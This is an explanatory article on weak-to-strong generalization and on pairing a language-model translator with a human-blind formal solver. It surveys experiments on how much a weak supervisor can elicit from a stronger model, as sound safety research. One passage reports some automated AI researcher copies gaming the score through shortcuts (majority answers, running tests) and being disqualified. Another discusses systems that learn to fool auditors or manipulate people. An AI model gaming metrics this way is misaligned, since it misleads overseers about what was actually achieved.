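# Weak-to-strong generalization and the capability gap between a translator model and a formal solver

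## What are a translator and a formal solver, and what is the gap between them?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable model, or of a person, and ends up better at the task than its teacher. Researchers study it because people may soon have to supervise AI systems that outperform them. Supervising a model here means supplying the labels or judgements used to train or check it. Much of this work is elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has.

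The problem takes a particular form in some proposals for safer AI that split the work between two systems, a translator and a solver. The translator is a language model that deals with people. It turns their requests into formal problems and turns the solver's answers back into ordinary language. The solver finds answers or proofs for those formal problems. In stricter versions, the solver is also human-blind, meaning its developers train it without data about people, so it has no learned model of what humans want or how they behave. Proponents hope such a solver could become very strong without becoming good at manipulating people. The drawback is that a weaker system has to specify the solver's tasks and interpret its output.

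No published experiment seems to have measured, on an actual translator-solver pair, how much more capable the solver can be than the translator before the pair stops working. The evidence comes from related experiments, and how much of it applies to such a pair is open to dispute.

### One request, from start to finish

In an invented example, a ward manager asks for a four-week rota for twelve nurses. Nobody should work a day shift straight after a night shift, someone senior should always be on duty, and weekends should be shared fairly.

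The translator has to write a specification, the formal statement of the problem. It could introduce a variable x(n, d, s) that equals 1 if nurse n works shift s on day d and 0 if not, and then list conditions:

- For every nurse and day, the x values over the three shifts add up to at most 1.
- For every day and shift, the x values over all nurses add up to at least 2 (the manager never gave this number, so the translator had to ask for it or look it up).
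- For every nurse and day, x(n, d, night) + x(n, d+1, day) ≤ 1.
- For every day and shift, the x values over the senior nurses add up to at least 1.
- With W(n) as the number of weekend shifts for nurse n, the difference between the largest and the smallest W(n) is as small as possible.

The solver receives only this. Each nurse has four options a day, three shifts or a day off, which makes 4^336 possible rotas, or roughly 10^202. The solver has to find a good one without trying them all. It returns a table of zeros and ones. If the table gives every nurse the same number of weekend shifts, no rota could do better, and the table is enough to show that. If the smallest difference it finds is one shift, it also has to return a proof that a difference of zero is impossible.

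The proof checker is next. It is a small program that mechanically confirms that an answer satisfies the specification. It adds up the rows and columns and, if there is a proof, checks it line by line. It doesn't need to be able to make a schedule. The translator then puts the table into sentences that the manager can read.

The rota can still be bad even if every one of these steps goes right. The translator may have taken "senior" to mean a pay band, and one of the well-paid nurses may have joined the ward only last week. Or one nurse might work two whole weekends and have two off, while another works one day on each of the four. Both have four weekend shifts, so the specification treats them as equal, and the checker accepts the rota. The manager needed a faithful specification, one that means what she asked for, and the checker doesn't test whether the specification is faithful.

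The same problem occurs in software. Suppose an engineer asks for proof that a sorting routine works, and the translator writes a specification requiring the output to be in ascending order for every input list. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. If the engineer had also asked the solver to write the routine, a stronger search would probably make the problem worse, because the routine that returns an empty list is also the easiest to prove correct. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once somebody optimizes for it. The paper argues that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially when it is used with a system that has strong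 optimization or planning abilities.

Within its limits, the checker deserves a lot of trust because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognize, and note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. In Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, a small section of code called the kernel does this. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

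Without a checker, the solver's bugs reach the user. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, give examples from computer algebra systems, which manipulate equations for scientists. In one example, a system integrates xⁿ to xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1), which fails at n = −1, where the right answer is ln x. In another, a system gives x = 1 as the solution to an equation whose left side is undefined there. Such errors can spread through a long calculation before anyone notices.

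### Why keep people out of the training data?

Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early argument for a human-blind solver in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. The engineers test it on made-up city data, and the designs look sensible. The example raises the question of how much this result should reassure the engineers.

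How much human auditors can learn from a design that looks good depends on whether the system models human approval. If it does, its designs are selected both for being good and for looking good, and the auditors can only measure the second. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who practises on past exam papers, whose score reveals less about their grasp of the material as it rises. If the system does not model approval, a design that looks good is better evidence of a good design, because the search did not select for appearance.

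They have two other reasons. A system with a good psychological model of people can much more easily manipulate them or hide its activity from them. Software also has bugs, and if one leaves a system maximizing the wrong thing without limit, they would rather it maximize puzzle solving than something close to human preferences, where a flipped sign could be very bad.

The independence is incomplete, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede, so human-blindness is a matter of degree. Engineers reject odd-looking designs and debug the system that produced them. Over many rounds, this selects for designs that fool the engineers, even if the system doesn't model people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that does. Problems also contain information about the people who pose them. A transit network is for passengers, and even abstract puzzles hold information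 about their designers.

They do not propose a translator. They want useful tasks turned into "human-independent" ones by people alone, or by systems that do not model humans, and a language model trained on human text is neither. But they also find it hard to see how anybody could automate that step without modelling humans. The translator and solver pair looks like a compromise on this point, since it allows human modelling on the translator's side of the interface. On this reading, the solver's answer stays independent of human approval, but the summary that the ward manager reads does not, because the model that wrote it has plenty of information about what pleases people.

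STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, also covers only the solver. Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to confirm that its reasoning stays within those subjects. Even then, the model could build other models that reason beyond them. It would also be no use for research on aligning AI with people, since its safety comes from not modelling people.

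Sarma and Hay describe a closer parallel, a "domain-specific oracle" that a larger AI system queries for one kind of task. Computer algebra is their primitive example. A general system that sends formal questions to a mathematical specialist resembles a translator paired with a solver. But in their worst case, the system in the translator's role is the stronger one. It is superintelligent and exploits flaws in the oracle to give its user answers that are hard to verify.

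The closest match is a short passage by Dalrymple and colleagues. Their "guaranteed safe" AI has a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world), a safety specification and a verifier. They suggest building the verifier with an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. They also sketch a training loop in which a translation model turns informal statements into formal ones and a prover tries to prove them. If the proof succeeds, and the formal statement is useful for proving other statements in the same way as the informal one, the loop counts the translation as correct and trains the translation model on it. The prover trains on its own successful proofs.

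This setup pairs a translator with a solver, and the two improve together. But both are language models, and the agent's training includes mathematics and computer science in natural language, so it is human-blind only in the loose sense that its training text covers no other subjects. The requests come from published mathematics, which is already written carefully, rather than from ward managers. The faithfulness of a translation is also tested only indirectly, so a mistranslation that happened to be both provable and useful would pass.

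In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel, co-founder of a start-up that works on turning informal statements into formal ones, describes a user who asks an AI for a calculator app and then demands a proof that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. A theorem prover checks the proof. The same AI model writes both the app and the proof, so there is no capability gap between two models. Von Hippel acknowledges that the method covers only what somebody can prove or disprove, and that it would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

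### How strong are formal provers in late 2026?

Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The main account, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, reports 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems in the final proof. Dozens of agents worked in parallel. Human mathematical input was limited to occasional remarks about what to do next, but attempts failed until the team gave the agents a shared platform that tracked which statements still needed proofs. Claude followed a known argument, a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, so the result measures skill at writing formal proofs more than skill at discovering them.

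On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed the 17-million-line proof with Claude and steered the research, so the result is the joint work of a person and a model. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit behind the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalize mathematics, certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct, in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Ten months earlier, the milestones that Lean FRO listed for January 2026 included a system that solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates.

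Neither result came from a human-blind solver. The Fermat run used a general-purpose research model, and Claude is a language model that converses with people. The field has also moved away from specialist systems elsewhere. Google DeepMind entered the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which worked in formal languages. A year later it won gold with a version of its general model Gemini that worked entirely in ordinary language, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reported. The late-2026 records therefore show what a solver can do at its best, but not whether one could do as well without human text, which may well be harder.

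### Stating, solving and reading

A capability gap is a difference in ability between two systems, measured in a specified way on a particular skill. The translator and solver together need at least three skills: stating a problem formally, solving it, and reading the answer. The solver may be far better than the translator at solving problems, but it is worse at stating them, because a human-blind solver cannot take a request in English. A single figure for the gap would average the solver's large advantage in one skill with its large handicap in another.

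The prover records concern solving formal problems and provide little information about stating them. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line (no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n greater than 2), and Lean's main library already contained that line, so Anthropic could have a program compare its statement with the library's. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two tools did the same for the Riemann hypothesis. But no library holds the correct formal version of what a ward manager means by "fair". Most requests from ordinary life have no reference statement to compare the specification with, and most of the difficulty is in stating them formally.

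Even in mathematics, the formal version may not match the words. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean verification. Four weeks later, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, both proofs solve the problem, and the error was in matching the Lean code to the paper.

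When a translator is paired with a solver, a weaker party depends on a stronger one in three places. The first is between the person and the translator. The ward manager cannot read inequalities, so she approves the translator's description of them. She would catch a wrong staffing number if she saw it, but the description may leave out how the translator interpreted the word "senior". Her position is closest to that of the non-experts in sandwiching experiments, who supervise a model that knows more than they do. As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. The manager could then compare a rota with split weekends to one without and say at once which she meant.

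The translator cannot judge the solver's search and does not have to, because a proof checker does most of the checking. But the translator must close gaps in the specification before the search starts, and the better the search, the more the answer can differ from anything the translator anticipated. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the weaker model instead labels examples to train the stronger one. The usual score is the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance that training closes.

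Last, someone has to read the returned answer, first the translator and then the person. The checker certified the Riemann proof within a day, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, International Business Times reported. Alpöge does not yet follow all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and researchers are now trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. Confirmation alone is very valuable for a theorem, because the statement is short and people can inspect it, but for a plan that somebody has to carry out, it covers only the conditions the translator wrote down. The ward manager can look at her rota and spot the nurse who never gets a free weekend, but she could not do this if the plan were as long as the Riemann proof.

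## How much of a strong model's ability can a weaker supervisor bring out?

To calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), researchers need the weak supervisor's result on a task, the result of the strong student that learned from the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling, which is the result of the same strong model when it learns from correct labels. Then:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

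If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR would be 0 for a student that copied its supervisor exactly and 1 for a student that did as well as it would have with correct labels. It is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

Because PGR is a fraction of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, a student with the same PGR falls further below its ceiling when the gap is wider. The shortfall is (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − weak supervisor), which is 15 points in the example. If the supervisor were right 85% of the time instead of 60%, a PGR of 0.5 would leave a shortfall of only 2.5 points. To get that close to the ceiling with the 60% supervisor, the student would need a PGR of about 0.92.

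PGR also doesn't account for how well the strong model performed before fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a task. A large model can often do a task fairly well without it. After fine-tuning on weak labels, the model may beat its supervisor, and so have a positive PGR, while doing worse than it did before. This problem arose in experiments with both chess puzzles and chatbots.

### The OpenAI experiments

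Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set the pattern for this research. They worked at OpenAI and used a small model in place of a human supervisor. For each task they did three training runs:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor, and they had it label a fresh set of examples, on which it made mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on the supervisor's labels. This was the strong student, and it never saw the correct answers.
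3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the ceiling.

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The largest had used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. By a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, Burns and colleagues mean a small model from this family, not the original GPT-2.

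For the first kind of task, language, the team converted 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question became several questions about whether a given answer was right. Guessing would score 50%. The supervisor's labels were probabilities, so they also gave the student a measure of the supervisor's uncertainty.

The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess. The models received the moves of a game as text and had to produce the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled 50,000 others with the move it predicted was best. The models' pretraining data already included games by players rated at least 1800 Elo.

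The last task was reward modelling, a step in training chatbots. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's ChatGPT data and measured only how often the predictions were right. They left open whether a reward model with a good PGR would still predict preferences well once a chatbot was trained against it, which is the Goodhart problem again.

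### How recovery changed with the gap

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of models, and Burns and colleagues say it isn't obvious why this should happen. The share of the gap that the students recovered varied a lot by task.

On the language tasks, plain fine-tuning on weak labels gave a PGR above 0.2 even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. For the largest students, it was often above 0.5. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and also with the size of the student, even though a larger student widens the gap between them. So two pairs with the same gap in compute could have quite different PGRs, depending on how capable both models were.

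The chess results showed the opposite pattern. Under the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and students hardly improved as they got larger. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the gap between supervisor and student was small. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, because a larger model had a higher ceiling and got little closer to it. Some strong students even chose worse moves after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than the same models did with no fine-tuning.

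The difference matters to anyone who keeps the same translator while moving to stronger solvers. With each new solver, the translator would bring out a larger share of the available gain if the pair behaved like the language tasks, and a smaller share if it behaved like chess. Chess is the closest of the three tasks to what a formal solver does, which is a reason to take the pessimistic pattern seriously, but applying either pattern to a translator and solver is an inference.

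Results for reward modelling were poor at every gap. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in compute, so a narrow gap does not guarantee good recovery. Burns and colleagues could not explain why PGR was so much lower for reward modelling than for the language tasks, and they left the question for future work.

### Letting the student disagree

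Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor, including when the supervisor is wrong, and at large gaps students tended to overfit to those errors. Burns and colleagues tried to counter this by changing the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Their confidence loss adds a term that favours the student's own answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

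Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" for example x, f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula gives the same result as ordinary training on a blended label, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x).

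Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Training on the supervisor's label alone pulls the student towards 0.3. If the student's rounded answer is given a weight α of 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student still answers "yes". Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, so the student learned from the supervisor at first and more from its own answers later.

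With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. (The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for plain training, about half of the gap for GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor.) With this loss, GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. That is a lot to get from such a weak supervisor, but GPT-4 still fell roughly a model generation short of what it could do.

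The benefit of the confidence loss depended on the capability gap between student and supervisor. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, and on some datasets it didn't help at any student size. It presumably works only when the student's own first guess is more reliable than the supervisor's label, which is more likely when the student is much stronger than the supervisor.

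The method also relied on the researchers having balanced the datasets, which let them set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as "yes". This is practical only when a task has few possible answers. The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models, but Burns and colleagues showed the large gains only on yes-or-no questions. A specification for a nurses' rota can take an enormous number of forms, and these results don't indicate how well the method would work there.

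### Crossing the gap in steps

In chess, PGR was high across small gaps and low across large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several small steps, which they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one. They ran three rounds, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, and used 50,000 new puzzles in each round.

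Some invented numbers show why this can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and the final student's ceiling is 80%. If PGR for a single jump is 0.05, the student reaches only 23%. Now put in two intermediate models with ceilings of 40% and 60%, and suppose that each step has a PGR of 0.4:

- The first intermediate model reaches 20 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 28%.
- The second reaches 28 + 0.4 × (60 − 28) = 40.8%.
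- The final student reaches 40.8 + 0.4 × (80 − 40.8), or about 56.5%.

The overall PGR is then about 0.61. But each model falls short of its own ceiling, so the next step is wider than planned. The second step covers 32 points instead of 20. If PGR falls as steps get wider, as it did in chess, the later steps will recover less than 0.4. The gain therefore depends on how quickly PGR falls and how many intermediate models are available. Theoretical work on stepwise oversight tries to calculate this trade-off.

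Bootstrapping improved PGR in the real chess experiment, especially for larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off under plain training. In early tests, bootstrapping produced only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so intermediate models had little to improve. Anyone considering intermediate models would first need to know whether PGR falls as the gap grows on their own task.

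A different method helped with reward models. Before training the student on weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, with the raters' preferences removed. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4 when they also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only by looking at the correct labels. So part of the problem was that the student was not familiar enough with the kind of text it was judging. But some of the answers in those conversations came from people or stronger models, and the student may have learned from their quality.

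### Two reasons the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and human supervision of superhuman models. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. Such a model might easily reproduce its human supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small language models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. A human supervisor may therefore get less out of a superhuman model than the experiments suggest for the same gap in compute.

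The other difference is what the student already knows. GPT-4's pretraining text probably contained science questions much like those in the test, with answers written by capable people. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out something the model had already seen. People may never have demonstrated a superhuman model's best abilities in writing, which may make those abilities harder to elicit.

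The team tested this second concern in one small experiment, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from pictures without labels. The students still did far better than AlexNet, although the only labels they had seen were AlexNet's. That is encouraging, but people easily recognize what is in a picture, so the test doesn't cover abilities beyond human ones.

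### Repeating the experiment at narrower gaps

Most later studies use small open models, and none of those described below has a gap close to seven orders of magnitude. The interpretability team at the research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (eight billion) as the student. The team trained on 25 datasets, most of them from the OpenAI study, and excluded four on which every model was almost perfect. PGR was positive on the other 21. This is good evidence that students also beat their supervisors outside OpenAI's models.

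The confidence loss helped much less. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.135). EleutherAI relates this to the size of the compute gap, which it estimates by assuming that compute grows roughly with the square of a model's parameters. By that rule, a model with 16 times as many parameters needs about 256 times the compute, a gap of between two and three orders of magnitude. The confidence loss also made little difference at gaps of that size in OpenAI's results. The two studies are therefore consistent, but the replication did not test OpenAI's most impressive figure, a PGR of nearly 0.8.

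EleutherAI also tried removing the most doubtful labels, training a fresh student on the first student's answers, and several other changes. None consistently improved the results. The team suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks, but adds that its negative results might not hold for larger models.

A more direct way to study the gap is to keep the student fixed and change the supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) did this with Qwen-14B as the student, although its aim was to test a new training method. The two supervisors were Qwen-1.8B and GPT-2, this time the original 2019 model. The student's ceilings on the three tasks were 93.4% for SciQ (science questions), 89.9% for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension) and 89.7% for CosmosQA (common sense applied to a text).

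| Task | Supervisor and its accuracy | Student's accuracy, plain training | PGR, plain training | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2, 64.7% | 77.9% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B, 83.8% | 88.1% | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2, 64.9% | 65.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B, 78.9% | 80.9% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2, 67.2% | 72.0% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
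| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B, 79.1% | 81.4% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

On SciQ and CosmosQA, plain training recovered almost the same fraction of the gap (PGR) under both supervisors, but the student's accuracy was lower under GPT-2, by about ten points on SciQ and about nine on CosmosQA. PGR alone therefore doesn't show the harm done by the wider gap. On BoolQ, the wider gap lowered both PGR and accuracy, and the student ended up barely better than GPT-2.

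On BoolQ, with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than GPT-2 itself. The student probably learned so little about the task from GPT-2's labels that the method reinforced the student's own wrong guesses. In OpenAI's results, the method helped most at the widest capability gaps, but those results were medians over 22 datasets, and Burns and colleagues also found individual datasets on which it did harm. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 differs from the Qwen models in more than size and there are only three datasets.

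Lang and colleagues propose a selective method that uses the supervisor's labels only where they seem necessary. They train the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. The estimate was 99.6% for an easy question about which disease results when the cell cycle is out of control. It was 13.4% for a question about what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain, where the suggested answer, "acid snow", was wrong. The strong model trains on its own answer when the estimate is high and on the supervisor's label when it is low, after the method has adjusted that label towards the labels of similar questions.

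This method gave the best PGR in every row of the table, but part of the gain came from extra information. The model learned to estimate its own knowledge by training on ARC, another set of science questions, with the correct answers. Adding ARC to the training data without using the estimates to choose labels raised PGR on SciQ under Qwen-1.8B from 0.45 to 0.64, and the full method added only 0.06 more. Choosing the labels contributed more on CosmosQA, where the subject is further from ARC. Reliable answers to some related questions may therefore help as much as a better way of using unreliable answers.

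### How Anthropic's automated researchers nearly closed a gap

When the capability gap is narrow, a better method can bring out much more of the student's ability. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for another five days and reached 0.97.

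Each copy worked in its own workspace, shared results with the others on a forum, and submitted methods to a server that returned their PGR. The researchers gave each copy a different and deliberately vague starting idea, such as looking at the student's internal workings or changing the weight of some examples. When the copies were not given different starting ideas, they soon settled on similar ones, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The main run took 800 hours of combined research time and cost about $18,000.

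The team then applied the best method to two subjects that the copies had not worked on. PGR was 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The coding result was still double what the best human-tuned method achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. Both subjects used the same two models, with the same difference in parameters, so a gap that is workable for one kind of problem may not be workable for another.

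In a larger trial, the team used the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic points out that this was an early attempt, with one method and a simple way of scoring it, but also that the automated researchers tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. The 0.97 is therefore best treated as a result for this pair of small models.

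Some of the copies found ways to get a high score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. In a coding task that required the student to judge whether a program was correct, another ran the program on some tests and took the answer from the results. The team disqualified both.

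They were right to do so, since the experiment was about learning from a weak supervisor. But a system with a translator and a solver would use something very like the coding shortcut by design, because a proof checker also replaces the weaker party's judgement with a mechanical test. The study had no formal solver, so this comparison is an inference.

The headline score was also obtained with feedback that people supervising a superhuman model will not have. Calculating PGR requires the correct answers, and the server returned a score based on those answers every time the copies submitted a method, so they could keep whatever worked. Burns and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, but set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end. EleutherAI makes the related point that even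 if a strong model generalizes in the right way, somebody has to verify this with a more reliable signal than ordinary human judgement.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical account, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. That seems fair for problems with a single number to improve. Anthropic chose this problem partly because it has such a number, and picked this pair of models because the gap was substantial, the supervisor did better than chance, and both models were small enough for quick experiments. The study is strong evidence that the known methods, rather than the gap itself, limited PGR to 0.23. Nobody has put comparable effort into studying how the best achievable PGR changes as the gap widens.

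### When the student was better off untrained

Work on chatbots uses a different kind of supervision, in which the weak model writes whole answers and the strong model learns from them. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) is useful here because it compares every trained student with the same model before training. It used Qwen2.5-3B as the weak model and Qwen2.5-7B as the strong one, both already trained to follow instructions. Another AI model judged their answers against those of a reference model, and the score was the average win rate over two benchmarks.

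Before any weak supervision, the 7B model scored 35.2 and the 3B model 22.8. After plain training on the 3B model's answers, the 7B model scored 23.4. This was almost twelve points lower than before but still slightly above its supervisor, so PGR with any reasonable ceiling would have been just above zero. A version of the confidence loss did little better, at 25.3. With a Llama 8B student and a Llama 3B supervisor, plain training left the student below its supervisor. The strong models already had the skill, and training them to imitate weaker answers made them use less of it. The gaps between student and supervisor were tiny by OpenAI's standards, yet the outcome was much worse than on the language tasks.

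The paper's own method avoids some of this by measuring how training changed the weak model. The researchers first improve the 3B model with preference training, which teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones. As the improved model writes, the method compares it with the original and favours words that have become more likely. The strong model trains on the resulting answers, then learns to prefer them to its own. The strong model's score rose to 52.7.

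Gains were larger when the two models were closer in size. A 7B model improved significantly more when supervised by another 7B model than by a 1.5B model. But the paper also reports larger gains when a 3B model supervised a 7B model than when a 1.5B model supervised a 3B model. The stronger model is roughly twice the size of the weaker one in both pairs, but both models in the larger pair are more capable. This agrees with the OpenAI language results, where a larger supervisor and a larger student each raised PGR.

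Two details limit the conclusions we can draw from this. The 7B-to-7B case has no gap in size, so it is more a comparison of self-improvement with weak supervision than of two gaps. The weak models' preference training also relied on rankings from a reward model with 8 billion parameters, larger than any of the Qwen models in the main comparison, so some of what the strong student learned may have come from the reward model.

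Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, also have the student learn from the difference between two weaker models. Their student is Qwen3-8B, and in one experiment the weaker models are Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. A language model gives each possible next word (strictly, each piece of a word) a score before it turns the scores into probabilities. The method takes the difference between the two weaker models' scores and adds it to those of the original 8B model:

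target scores = 8B scores + α × (4B scores − 0.6B scores)

The student writes its own solutions and trains towards the probabilities that these target scores imply. The reasoning is that whatever makes the 4B model better than the 0.6B model may also help the 8B model, while the limits the two weak models share cancel out. If α is too small, the target hardly differs from the student's starting point, but if it is too large, the target is too unlike the student's own writing to be useful.

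The student's average accuracy rose from 17.0% to 23.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, and from 57.6% to 58.8% on three coding benchmarks. Both of the weaker models that supervised it had lower averages in both subjects than the student had before training. The gains were modest and again depended heavily on the subject.

Another experiment in the same paper had a more impressive result, but there the smaller teacher was far better at the task than the student. The researchers had first trained the 4B teacher intensively on mathematics, and it scored 48.8%. The 8B student started at 17.0% and reached 51.8%. Task ability is the measure that matters for supervision, so the student was the weaker model despite its size. Comparing models by size or compute is convenient, but it can misidentify the stronger one when either has had special training, as a formal solver would.

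These later experiments all cover models within a fairly small range, and Yu and colleagues leave open how far weak supervision can improve a stronger student before it stops helping. The main evidence for wide gaps is still the 2023 OpenAI study, which found a PGR of nearly 0.8 on yes-or-no questions and close to zero in chess.

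## When does a strong model correct its teacher's errors, and when does it copy them?

A student trained to reproduce an unlimited supply of weak labels would copy its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes. In practice, Burns and colleagues found that students usually outperform their supervisors. The most common explanation is that the student already knows much of the task before it sees any labels.

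### What the labels have to supply

A language model that can write complicated code probably also holds information about whether a piece of code does what the user asked. Burns and colleagues argue that weak labels only have to indicate to such a model which of its existing representations the trainer cares about, rather than teach it anything new.

Suppose a weak supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% of them wrong. The strong student already represents sentiment from pretraining, and sentiment matches the other 80% of the labels. If the student can't easily pick up a pattern in the errors, learning to sort by sentiment is the quickest way to reduce the training loss. The student will then correctly label many of the reviews the supervisor got wrong.

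Some of OpenAI's smaller experiments support this account. On seven language tasks, the team put five correctly labelled examples into the prompt and did no fine-tuning. Most models did badly, but on many tasks the largest models did about as well as after fine-tuning, so five examples were enough to bring out what those models knew. Accuracy was lower when the five labels came from a weak supervisor, so the supervisor's errors still did some harm.

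Another experiment used linear probes, which are classifiers that predict an answer from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Probes trained with correct labels on the original strong models averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. When the strong models were first fine-tuned on weak labels, probes trained with correct labels reached 78%, clearly better than the fine-tuned models' own answers. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the models' activations, even where the models did not give it.

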